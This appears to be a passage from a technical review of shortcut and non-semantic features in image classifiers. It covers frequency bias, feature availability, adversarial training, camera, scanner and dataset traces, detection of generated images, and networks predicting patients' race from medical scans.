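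The networks were trained on 3,200 examples, and results were averaged over ten runs. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the stronger one. When the shortcut was strong enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive than the other feature. One such network had a bias of 0.53. In a test where the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature but only 85% predictive, deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums, showed little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer made them biased.

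Hermann and colleagues derived that a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, is more sensitive to whichever of two features has the larger product a × μ. Here a is the feature's strength, and μ is its average distance from zero, in standard deviations, on the correct side for the class. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. If this result were exact, the network would be more sensitive to the 85% feature once it was about 1.24 times as strong as the 90% one. The derivation assumes very little variation within each class and approximates the network's formula, so it predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

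Even linear networks can learn shortcuts, for a different reason. A shortcut can dominate simply because relying on it gives the best fit to the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) calculates the best least-squares fit when most training examples contain the shortcut. Suppose one group holds 95% of the examples and another holds 5%, their mean vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the variance within each group is 1. The best fit then gives the larger group's feature a weight of 0.49 and the smaller group's feature a weight of 0.05. With no variation within the groups, both weights would be 1.

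A pattern can be too faint for people to see and still be highly available to a fully connected network, which can add it up over the whole image. In the earlier worked example, each of the 3,072 pixel values shifts by only 0.054, but together the shifts have a length of 3 in pixel space, compared with 1 for the robust number. In real photographs, however, fine detail usually has much less total strength than broad areas of light and dark.

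Hermann and colleagues also tested availability in images. They drew a circle and a square, used each shape's colour as a feature, and made one shape larger to make its feature more available. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller shape's.

They then used the Waterbirds images, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label while making the background more predictive. As they did this, the networks' accuracy on birds over the wrong background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour improved accuracy on these birds. This is controlled evidence that availability matters in photographs, although people can see the features involved.

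### The order of learning

Training picks up some frequencies earlier than others. Wang trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another with shuffled labels, and regularly tested both on blurred versions of their training images. When the blurred images kept only about 5% of the frequency grid, the network trained on true labels classified roughly 40% of them correctly after one pass through the data. The network trained on shuffled labels hardly learned to classify them.

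Shuffling changes only the labels, so the labels clearly affect what the network learns. The result fits the earlier suggestion that networks learn low frequencies first because these generalise better. The test is weaker evidence that a network trained on shuffled labels treats all frequencies equally, because such a network has to memorise individual images, and blurring removes details that distinguish them.

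Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, tracked the order more closely by measuring how sensitive a CIFAR-10 network's loss was to each frequency after each pass. The loss was most sensitive to low frequencies at first, then to middle ones, and within about 20 passes to high ones, where it stayed for most of the remaining 180. Test accuracy rose fastest during the first 15 passes, which suggests that low frequencies contributed most of the improvement, but this is only a correlation in time.

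Their controlled experiments separated how strong a frequency is from how well it predicts the class. They used filters to add high-frequency content to every CIFAR-10 image, and trained one network on images where all classes shared the same filters and another on images where each class had its own, so that the added detail also indicated the label. Early in training, both networks' sensitivity to each frequency was roughly proportional to its strength in the altered images. The network trained with class-specific filters later classified 68.2% of images correctly from their high-frequency part alone (frequencies beyond radius 12). The network trained with shared filters reached 15.5%, compared with 27.2% for a network trained on ordinary images. Strength therefore seems to affect what a network responds to early in training, but high-frequency content also has to predict the class for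 the network to make good use of it.

Another experiment combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of an image from a different class and gave the result the second image's label. The table compares how a network trained on these combinations and an ordinary network performed on filtered versions of normal photographs.

| Radius of the split | Low part, ordinary training | Low part, combined images | High part, ordinary training | High part, combined images |
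|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 10.0% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 76.3% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 64.2% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 40.0% | 11.4% | 11.1% |

At radius 12, the same kind of network went from getting almost nothing from the high frequencies to classifying 64.2% of images with them. The photographs already contained this information, but ordinary training left much of it unused because an easier source was available. Even with the combined images, the network was sensitive to the low frequencies first, although they no longer helped, but its sensitivity shifted to the high frequencies much sooner than in ordinary training.

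However, networks do not always learn low frequencies first. In their 2023 study of frequency shortcuts, Wang and colleagues made four artificial datasets, each with four classes. In each dataset, one class used only one frequency band, while the others used more. A ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when that band was the highest. This suggests that networks first learn whatever distinguishes a class most clearly. In photographs, that is often a low-frequency pattern.

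The same researchers found similar behaviour in ten ImageNet classes, though the evidence here is only correlational. Pictures of zebras have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while pictures of hummingbirds are weak at almost all frequencies. A ResNet-18 learned both classes early, but early learning did not always lead to a strong shortcut. When the researchers kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for each class, the network recognised 80% of the zebras and 40% of the hummingbirds.

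### Fragile parts of visible patterns

The frequency experiments treat coarse and fine content as separate sources of information, but a fragile pattern may be a small part of something that people can see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguished three kinds of feature:

- Robust features respond to large, recognisable patterns, such as a whole dog.
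- Entangled non-robust features respond to small parts of those patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
- Separate non-robust features respond to artefacts in the dataset that are independent of the recognisable patterns. Camera and scanner traces could be examples.

To test whether networks learn entangled features, they combined two constructions from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained classifiers on relabelled adversarial images, which should make the classifiers depend on non-robust features. They tested these classifiers on images rebuilt from the activations of adversarially trained networks, where only robust features should indicate the class. If all non-robust features were artefacts separate from robust features, the classifiers should do no better than chance.

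| Test images | Trained with random labels | Trained with permuted labels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9, ordinary | 49.2% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9, rebuilt | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

The ranges cover source networks trained against attacks with Euclidean limits from 1/16 to 1. The permuted labels, like the shifted labels described earlier, give the stricter test. On CIFAR-10, the permuted-label classifier beat chance by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Springer and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because any robust features the classifier had learned should have lowered its accuracy. The ImageNet-9 results look stronger, but the 11.1% chance baseline is too low if dogs dominate this dataset as they do Restricted ImageNet.

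The test also relies on the rebuilt images containing only robust features, and later results from Crawford and colleagues cast doubt on this. Their explanation is that copying a large pattern also copies its fragile details, which is itself a form of entanglement. The experiment is controlled and supports the existence of entangled features, but it does not show how common they are compared with separate artefacts.

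Entanglement could also explain why separately trained networks share only some of their fragile features. One network may learn the texture of a dog's nose and another the fur around its ears. In line with this, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another ordinary network's activations, and 79.9% when the source network had some adversarial training, with perturbations limited to 1/16. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label also transferred much better from these slightly robust networks. Springer and colleagues conclude that networks share more of their robust features than their fragile ones.

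### Training settings

Wang also changed one training setting at a time and compared accuracy on the low- and high-frequency parts of CIFAR-10 images. The article reports the results mostly as curves and does not establish how much they vary between runs.

| Setting | Effect on the trained network |
|---|---|
| Larger batches (more images per training step) | Less affected by high frequencies |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | Little change |
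| Batch normalisation (rescaling activations within each batch) | Picked up more low and high frequencies |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels) | Picked up more high frequencies, with similar accuracy |
| Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam | Picked up far more high frequencies |
| AdaGrad, AdaDelta or RMSprop instead of Adam | Little change |
| ResNet instead of LeNet, AlexNet or VGG | Picked up fewer high frequencies |

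The optimiser result needs the most caution. Adam adapts the step size for each weight, while plain SGD uses one learning rate for all of them. The standard set-up had a learning rate of 0.0001, which is common for Adam but very small for SGD. If the SGD run used the same rate, its network may simply have trained much less.

Wang suggested that batch normalisation's rescaling strengthens fine patterns that would otherwise be too weak to learn. If so, batch normalisation should help less when the training images contain only low frequencies, and it did speed up training least when the images kept only the lowest ones. But those images also contain less to learn, so the result fits the explanation without confirming it.

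Studies disagree about the effect of mixup. Lin and colleagues found that it mainly increased the use of middle frequencies. With the split at radius 12, their mixup network correctly classified 85.4% of images from the low-frequency part (81.5% with ordinary training) and 13.4% from the high-frequency part (15.9% with ordinary training). CutMix, which pastes a patch from one image into another, improved both figures. Wang's experiments used a different network and optimiser, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

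Changing the loss function may not prevent shortcuts. The usual loss rewards a network for becoming ever more confident, and some researchers blame this for reliance on shortcuts. Lim and colleagues examined a penalty that keeps the network's outputs small. They proved that, as the penalty grows, a linear network approaches the least-squares solution, which can still depend on the shortcut. A small nonlinear network behaved the same way on two-dimensional data.

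### Augmentation and network design

In their 2023 frequency-shortcut study, Wang and colleagues also compared ways of altering the training images. For each network and class, they kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most. Each cell gives the share of that class's images the network still recognised, followed by the share of other images it wrongly put in the class.

| Network and augmentation | Zebra | Siamese cat | Container ship |
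|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 80% / 12% | 80% / 4% | 54% / 19% |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 22% / 1% | 18% / 6% |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 16% / 1% | 34% / 3% | 88% / 24% |
| ResNet-18, altered textures | 6% / 0% | 98% / 55% | 6% / 6% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 16% / 5% | 42% / 4% | 70% / 23% |
| VGG16, standard | 6% / 5% | 66% / 4% | 70% / 42% |

AutoAugment, which applies combinations of image changes chosen by an automatic search, weakened all three shortcuts. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, seems to have replaced a zebra shortcut with a stronger one for container ships. Training with altered textures reduced reliance on stripes but left a shortcut for Siamese cats, whose shape is distinctive. If an augmentation makes one predictive pattern unreliable, a network can still learn another that it leaves intact.

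The results for individual classes are uncertain. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each image changes a class's recognition rate by two percentage points. This method also misses some of the shortcuts that the researchers' later search found, so a low figure in the table doesn't rule out a shortcut.

The larger ResNet-50 had a weaker zebra shortcut than the ResNet-18, but stronger shortcuts for container ships and airliners. The two networks differ in design as well as size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size, and it gives no sign that a larger network avoids shortcuts altogether. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, which changed only the network, greater depth made the bias worse.

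### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the balance between features more directly than any of these settings. For a linear classifier, the effect can be worked out exactly. If an attack can change every input value by up to ε, the worst attack lowers the score for the correct class by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

where the w's are the classifier's weights. In effect, adversarial training charges ε for each unit of weight, and the weight is worth having only if the input contributes more than that.

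In the worked example, each pixel value contributes 0.054 per unit of weight on average, while an attack of 0.108 subtracts twice that. The best weight for all 3,072 pixel values is therefore zero, even though their sum predicts the class better than the robust number does. The robust number contributes 0.90 per unit and loses the same 0.108, so the classifier still uses it. With an attack of 0.03, the pixel values would be worth using again.

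Adversarial training therefore removes features because they are fragile, whether or not people can see them. It could keep a strong colour tint unrelated to the object and remove a faint but meaningful detail. Elimadi's toy network, which dropped its weak inputs under adversarial training, is consistent with this.

No simple formula like this applies to deep networks, but experiments suggest a similar effect. Wang found that an adversarially trained network responded less to the highest frequencies than an ordinary one. Neighbouring weights in its first-layer filters were also more similar, which makes a filter less responsive to fine detail. However, the adversarially trained network seemed more sensitive to the high-frequency part of an image when the split between low and high was at radius 4, which puts many middle frequencies in the high part. Adversarial training may therefore shift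 a network's reliance towards the middle frequencies instead of removing its reliance on everything above the lowest ones.

### Transformers and large pretrained encoders

Most of these experiments used small convolutional networks. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues (2025) found frequency shortcuts in all four models they tested: two ResNets, a vision transformer and a compact convolutional transformer. For the classes with the strongest shortcuts, the ResNets and the vision transformer recognised images containing only the shortcut frequencies better than complete images.

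The compact transformer had the most shortcuts, but for its strongest ones it did better on complete images. The researchers think it had also learned other features. It was about as accurate as the ResNet-50 (80.6% against 80.1%), so more shortcuts did not mean lower accuracy. This is a correlation, since the networks differ in several ways and the study did not isolate which differences mattered.

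Some researchers argue that self-attention, the operation in transformers that combines information from across the image, gradually weakens high frequencies from layer to layer. *Beyond Compression* (2026) examines where frequency information becomes easier or harder to read in vision models, and whether these changes are larger than expected from layers having fewer dimensions. This comparison is useful because a layer that compresses everything can make a pattern harder to read, even if the network has no particular tendency to discard that pattern.

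*HAFI-VLM* (2026) compared three large pretrained vision transformers: CLIP, trained on images and captions; DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and one trained with ordinary class labels. Each had its own pattern of frequencies from layer to layer, which stayed much the same across six benchmarks and barely changed with further training for a specific task.

If this holds more widely, pretraining may largely determine which fine patterns a later classifier can use. But the measurements only describe the frequencies in an encoder's internal activity. They don't establish that the encoder relies on non-semantic features, because a beak can produce middle or high frequencies as easily as an invisible pattern can. To test the effect of scale directly, researchers could train the same design at several sizes on the same images and measure how much each model relies on fragile features.

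### Predicting features before training

For a few features, how easily each can be read from an untrained network gives some indication of which ones training will favour. Hermann and Lampinen made pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They passed the pictures through AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the activations. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When two features predicted the label equally well, trained networks encoded colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture.

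The forecast was right for both pairs in both designs, but two pairs is a small sample. The order also depends on the images. In these pictures, networks relied more on shape than on texture, whereas ImageNet networks are known for relying on texture. A feature that is easy to read may also go unused. In the experiment with zeros and ones, the easy feature could still be read from the trained network even when it did not predict the label.

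Lim and colleagues proposed a measure for real photographs. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. When the network is very wide and uses a squared-error loss, the remaining error for each basic pattern in this table shrinks as

e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ is the strength of the pattern in the table. Patterns with a large λ are learned quickly. The researchers calculate a feature's availability from how closely it matches the strongest patterns. In a simple digit task, making a tell-tale patch larger increased its measured availability. For a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels were more available than the correct labels on both Waterbirds and the portrait collection CelebA.

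However, they had identified those shortcut labels by examining the trained network's mistakes, so this was not a forecast. The measure can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates. Fast learning also does not always lead to a large final influence. In their linear theory, making a feature's values larger can speed up its learning but reduce its final weight.

All of these methods compare features that someone has already listed, such as a colour or a background, so they allow rough forecasts for visible features in a known dataset. Researchers would first have to find candidate non-semantic features, and most extraction methods need a trained network to do that. Goh's linear directions can be found without one, so researchers could calculate each direction's predictivity and strength before training, but these directions cover only the simplest patterns that a deep network can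 learn.

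## Camera, scanner, dataset and image-generator traces

A photograph passes through a lens, a sensor, the camera's software, a compression program and often a website before it reaches a training set. Each step can leave a pattern unrelated to what the photograph shows. Springer and colleagues suggested that some non-robust features might be such traces. A trace predicts the label when images of one class have taken a different route from images of another. Engineers understand some traces well enough to use them as evidence, but for others, researchers can measure how well the signal predicts something without knowing what the signal is.

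### Sensor noise

No two pixels on a camera's sensor respond to light in exactly the same way, because manufacturing is never perfectly even. This gives every picture from the camera the same faint pattern, which people cannot see. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006), in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, used the pattern to work out which camera had taken a picture:

1. Collect many pictures from a known camera and run each one through a filter that removes noise.
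2. Subtract each filtered picture from its original, which leaves mostly noise, and average the results. Random noise and remnants of the scene tend to cancel, while the fixed pattern stays. The average is the camera's reference pattern.
3. Extract the noise from the picture in question and calculate its correlation with each camera's reference pattern.

Suppose the fixed pattern has a standard deviation of 1 brightness level and the other noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 100 pictures reduces the other noise to 1. A new million-pixel picture from the same camera would then have a correlation of about 0.07 with the reference pattern, while a picture from a different camera would have a correlation of 0, give or take 0.001. As in the earlier pixel-sum example, many parts too faint to see add up to a nearly certain prediction. The margin is smaller in practice, because edges in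 the scene survive the subtraction and neighbouring pixels are not independent.

*Determining digital image origin using sensor imperfections* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2005) tested an earlier version of the method on several thousand images, and the method picked the right camera out of nine every time. Two of the nine were the same model, so the method was not just recognising a manufacturer's software. It also worked on images that had since been JPEG-compressed or resized. The 2006 paper used about 320 images from nine cameras to estimate the rates of false matches and missed matches. Nine cameras are too few to measure directly how often a false match would occur among millions.

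MIT Technology Review's *A Photo's Fingerprint* (2006) compared a camera's sensor pattern noise to the scratches a gun barrel leaves on a bullet. Because the pattern comes from the camera's sensor, a region pasted in from elsewhere should lack the pattern of the camera that took the rest of the picture. *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, by Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, located forged regions by finding where the pattern was missing.

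Sensor noise is useful for identifying cameras, but a small, deliberate change can fake it. In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen consider an attacker who estimates a camera's noise pattern from a set of its pictures and adds it to a picture from another camera. They developed methods for exposing this. Investigators therefore know how such a fake could be made and can look for it.

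### Camera and processing settings

Lukáš and his colleagues designed a program to find one particular trace, but general-purpose networks also pick up traces of cameras and processing without being trained to. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. Some were trained on images with class labels, some on images alone, and some, such as CLIP, on images with captions. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict from the embedding how the image had been captured and processed.

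They first processed ImageNet pictures themselves, using six JPEG settings, three levels of sharpening and three interpolation methods, which are rules for filling in pixels when an image is resized. The changes are often too subtle to see. Encoders trained on captions could exceed 80% accuracy at identifying which setting was used for each type of processing, where guessing gives 17% for JPEG and 33% for the other two. The interpolation method was the hardest to identify. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about the processing.

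For camera settings, the researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs that still carried a record of the camera. The content of a picture can reveal the equipment used, since bird photographers, for example, favour certain lenses, so the researchers blanked out the central 95% of each picture and kept the photographers in the test set out of the training set. From the remaining border, every caption-trained encoder identified the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some passed 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. This is a modest signal, but it came from only 5% of each picture.

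To see whether the traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of the images nearest to it in the embedding. They processed the images so that those of the correct class had a different JPEG setting from the test image, while those of all other classes had the same setting as the test image. Accuracy fell substantially for some encoders, and it fell most for those trained on captions. Sharpening and resizing had smaller effects, and interpolation had hardly any.

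When the processing settings were random, or when all the labelled images differed from the test image in the same way, accuracy was only slightly lower than with identical processing. The trace reduces accuracy most when it is correlated with the class. A standard robustness test changes the processing of all test images alike, so it would largely fail to detect this effect. The correlated setup was artificial, though, because the researchers had to rebuild the labelled set for every test image.

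Their other experiment is closer to ordinary use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one picture, an encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the given picture. Some that were nearly perfect otherwise found the partner less than 85% of the time. Both pictures in a pair showed the same scene, so the drop in accuracy must come from how the pictures were taken. The encoders may be responding to visible differences, though, since phones and older cameras can differ noticeably in colour and contrast.

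Ramos and colleagues suspected that caption-trained encoders keep these traces because their training uses little augmentation. They trained one such design with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. The augmented version retained much less information about image processing, and processing affected its recognition much less. Augmentation had a smaller and less consistent effect on traces of camera settings. This controlled comparison shows that augmentation matters, but it is not the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another caption-trained family, retains less information about JPEG compression than similar encoders even though it does not use heavy augmentation.

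### Dataset origin

An image dataset also reflects its makers' choice of source, search method and rules for what to discard. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to tell which dataset an image came from and found that the datasets of the time were easy to tell apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with much larger datasets that should be more varied. It used a million training images each from YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages).

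A modern convolutional network identified the source dataset of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

Liu and He used a control to show that the network was not just memorising images. They drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise the training images if there were few enough of them, but it got only about 33% of new images right, which is chance level.

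They also tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of them. The other four, at 62.8% to 72.1%, are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl. A network that always recognised the third dataset but could not tell those two apart would score 66.7%. The source of the images therefore seems to affect accuracy a great deal.

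Images from different sources can differ in their subjects or in how the files were processed. To test for differences in processing, Liu and He degraded both the training and the test images in ways that should disrupt traces of compression or colour rounding.

| Change to all images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong random colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong added noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
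| Reduction to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduction to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

At 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, the network kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Fine compression traces are very unlikely to survive at that resolution, so they are not the main explanation. But the researchers applied only one change at a time, so a network could have used colour when the detail was gone and detail when the colours were unreliable. Neither cue has to be one that people associate with a dataset.

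Two further results suggest that much of the signal is semantic. Volunteers mentioned white backgrounds and products as signs of DataComp, and people and scenery as signs of YFCC. The features a network learns by telling datasets apart are also somewhat useful for recognising objects. A linear classifier using features learned from all six datasets reached 34.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 68.0% for a self-supervised network designed for general use.

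Liu and He concluded that the concrete form of the bias was still largely unclear. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) then applied transformations that isolate one type of information at a time, and attributed the bias mainly to differences in which objects and concepts each dataset covers. On that view, a dataset classifier often uses features that people can see but would not think to count. A single picture of a product on a white background is weak evidence of where it came from, and people are bad at tracking how common such pictures are in three collections.

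*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied the same test to licence-plate photographs and to 15 public collections of brain scans. The paper questions what the test measures, and instead groups images by their content without using labels. The doubt is reasonable, because a high score could mean that two collections show different things or that they show the same things through different equipment, which is a serious possibility with brain scans.

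### Generated images

Image generators leave traces for a reason that simple arithmetic can show. Many of them work on a small grid of numbers first and enlarge it in stages, which is called upsampling. One common method puts a zero between neighbouring values and then smooths the result with a short filter. Take a row that should come out perfectly even:

- start with 1, 1, 1 and insert zeros to get 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0
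- replace each value by the sum of itself and its two neighbours to get 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, away from the ends

The even row now alternates from pixel to pixel, which is the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. In two dimensions, the same effect gives a faint checkerboard. If the filter counts each neighbour at half weight, every value comes out as 1 and the pattern disappears. A generator learns its own filter weights, and some of the pattern remains unless those weights happen to cancel it. In the image's Fourier transform, the pattern appears as bright spots at regular positions, where a photograph usually has little energy. A detector can look for the spots directly or learn them from examples.

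Traces like this are easy to lose. Shrinking the image to half its size by averaging neighbouring pixels turns the alternating 1s and 2s into 1.5 everywhere. JPEG compression rounds the strength of each frequency in small blocks of the image, usually rounding high frequencies most coarsely. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 20, a trace with a strength of 6 becomes 0. A new generator with different filters may also leave a different pattern. There is therefore little reason to expect a detector that has learned only one generator's pattern to work on the next generator, or on a copy that a website has recompressed.

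Compression can also inflate a detector's score. If the real pictures in a test are JPEG files and the generated ones are not, a detector can score well by recognising JPEG. Its score means little unless both kinds of image have gone through the same processing. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier findings that compression differences have made evaluations misleading.

Newer detectors often apply a simple classifier to the embeddings of a large pretrained encoder, usually CLIP, instead of searching for one generator's trace. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) describes these detectors as robust and good at generalising to other generators. Ramos and colleagues suspect the detectors work for the same reason CLIP can recognise a JPEG setting.

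Asperti studied why the CLIP embeddings of human and generated paintings differ, rather than building a detector. He combined the two kinds of painting, including some human ones from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, and calculated the directions along which their embeddings varied most. This calculation uses no labels, yet the two kinds largely separated along these directions. One of his collections has 1,474 generated paintings from 19 generators, including recent ones such as Midjourney 7 and gpt-image-1.5.

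The separation persisted after greyscale conversion, cropping and drastic reductions in size. Drastic shrinking should remove a pixel-level upsampling trace, so such a trace is unlikely to be the main cause. Simple measures of brightness and edges explained only a little of the variation. A scattering transform, which summarises patterns at several sizes and positions, explained the most of any interpretable measure but still left a substantial part unexplained.

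Asperti also altered some generated paintings to move them along the main directions. Almost imperceptible changes, of no more than about 12 brightness levels out of 255, moved them a long way. An attacker could probably exploit this sensitivity against a detector that relied on the same directions.

The images of human paintings in these collections are photographs or scans of physical objects, while the generated paintings were never photographed or scanned. Since CLIP retains so much about how a picture was taken, part of the separation could come from the photography rather than the generator. Printing the generated paintings and photographing them under museum conditions would test this.

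### Patients' race in medical images

Nobody has yet explained how networks predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, the earlier example of a non-semantic feature that does not depend on fine detail. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), reports results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The table shows the main results for identifying Black patients and the results for several possible explanations.

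| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the same dataset as in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different dataset | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these factors performs nearly as well as the images themselves. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, or disease may contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest.

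Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the X-rays by frequency. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well even when the team's radiologists could not recognize the images as X-rays. With low-pass filtering, performance stayed high until the images were badly degraded. AUC was above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and still better than chance at 4 by 4. AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur.

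The signal was spread across the image. The researchers divided the X-rays into nine squares, and removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, the classifier performed almost as well with a single square as with the whole image.

Networks succeeded both on pictures of 4 by 4 pixels, which have only 16 values and no texture, and on severely high-pass-filtered pictures, which have fine texture but almost no information about which broad areas are light or dark. The two sets of networks can hardly have used the same pattern, so there may be no single "race feature" but many weak patterns, perhaps with different causes.

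The researchers also argued against differences in local practice as an explanation, because two of the datasets came from patients who had all been imaged in the same places by the same processes. Success across hospitals rules out a quirk of one scanner, but not a practice shared by many hospitals. For example, using different equipment for sicker patients could explain the result if race is related to how ill people are when they arrive.

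### Attempts to explain race prediction

*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) trained classifiers on the number of pixels of each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays, ignoring where those pixels were. The best AUC was 0.77, for separating Black patients from all others. Something about overall brightness therefore predicts race, but it accounts for only part of the result, since networks given whole images reached 0.99.

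The brightness signal could come from the patient or the machine, since body build and the operator's choice of voltage and exposure all affect how much of an X-ray is dark or light. Burns and colleagues repeated the tests on images from one model of scanner. When they held voltage and exposure fixed, one of their networks fell to 0.40 on the grey-level counts, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the classifier was unstable. Statistical tests still found differences between the groups, and networks given whole images stayed at 0.99, so those two settings cannot explain the main result.

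In *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR segmentation* (2024), researchers predicted race very accurately from a single heart MRI image, but less accurately from outlines of the heart. The networks responded most to areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin and image artefacts. The White patients in the sample happened to have been scanned earlier, and small changes in the scanning procedure since then could have left different artefacts. If so, the networks were partly detecting when a scan was made. The fat is part of the patient's body, so the signal in this dataset seems to come from both the patients and the scanning.

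Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, argued that confounders, factors related to both race and the image, explain how networks predict race from chest X-rays. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to name such factors with a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. It proposes differences from small samples, then scores each one on the full sets. They applied it to X-rays that a network had confidently classified as showing White or Asian patients. The differences it found mostly concerned medical devices, such as the position of a tube, and how often the images looked normal. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian group emphasised normal findings, compared with none for the White group.

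Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Their system can only propose differences that radiology has a name for, so it could not have found a pattern that radiologists do not see. On the benchmark they built for it, its first answer was right 47% of the time. Even if the system finds a difference between two groups of images, the network may not have used it to tell them apart. The position of a tube also cannot explain why one ninth of an X-ray is usually enough to predict race.

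Removing parts of the image is a more direct test. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and measured how well a new classifier could predict race from the networks' features. They compared whole X-rays, X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs, and X-rays with everything outside the lungs masked.

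| X-rays used | Race, same dataset | Race, other dataset | Disease, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping made race slightly harder to detect on data from another source and barely reduced diagnostic performance. It made no difference on data from the original source. Some of the information about race therefore seems to lie outside the lungs, but most of what these networks retained was still there after cropping.

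All the race figures in this table are far below the 0.94 to 0.99 reached by networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained to predict race. The fact that a network can be trained to predict race therefore doesn't show that a diagnostic network has learned to do so. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports a similar gap in mammograms, with an AUC of 0.95 for a network trained to predict race and 0.79 to 0.83 for classifiers built on networks first trained to measure breast density.

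In August 2026, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues still described the exact mechanism as unclear in *AI alignment in medical imaging*. Ramos and colleagues could photograph the same scene twice and change only the camera equipment. Researchers can't change a patient's race between X-rays, so Ma and colleagues use a generative model to alter the image and check whether a diagnosis changes. But the generative model learns what to alter from the same hospital images. If race is correlated with scanner settings in those images, the model may alter traces of the scanner along with features related to race. X-raying patients of all groups on one machine, with fixed settings and positioning, would separate the effects of race and equipment more cleanly.

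## Planting non-semantic features on purpose

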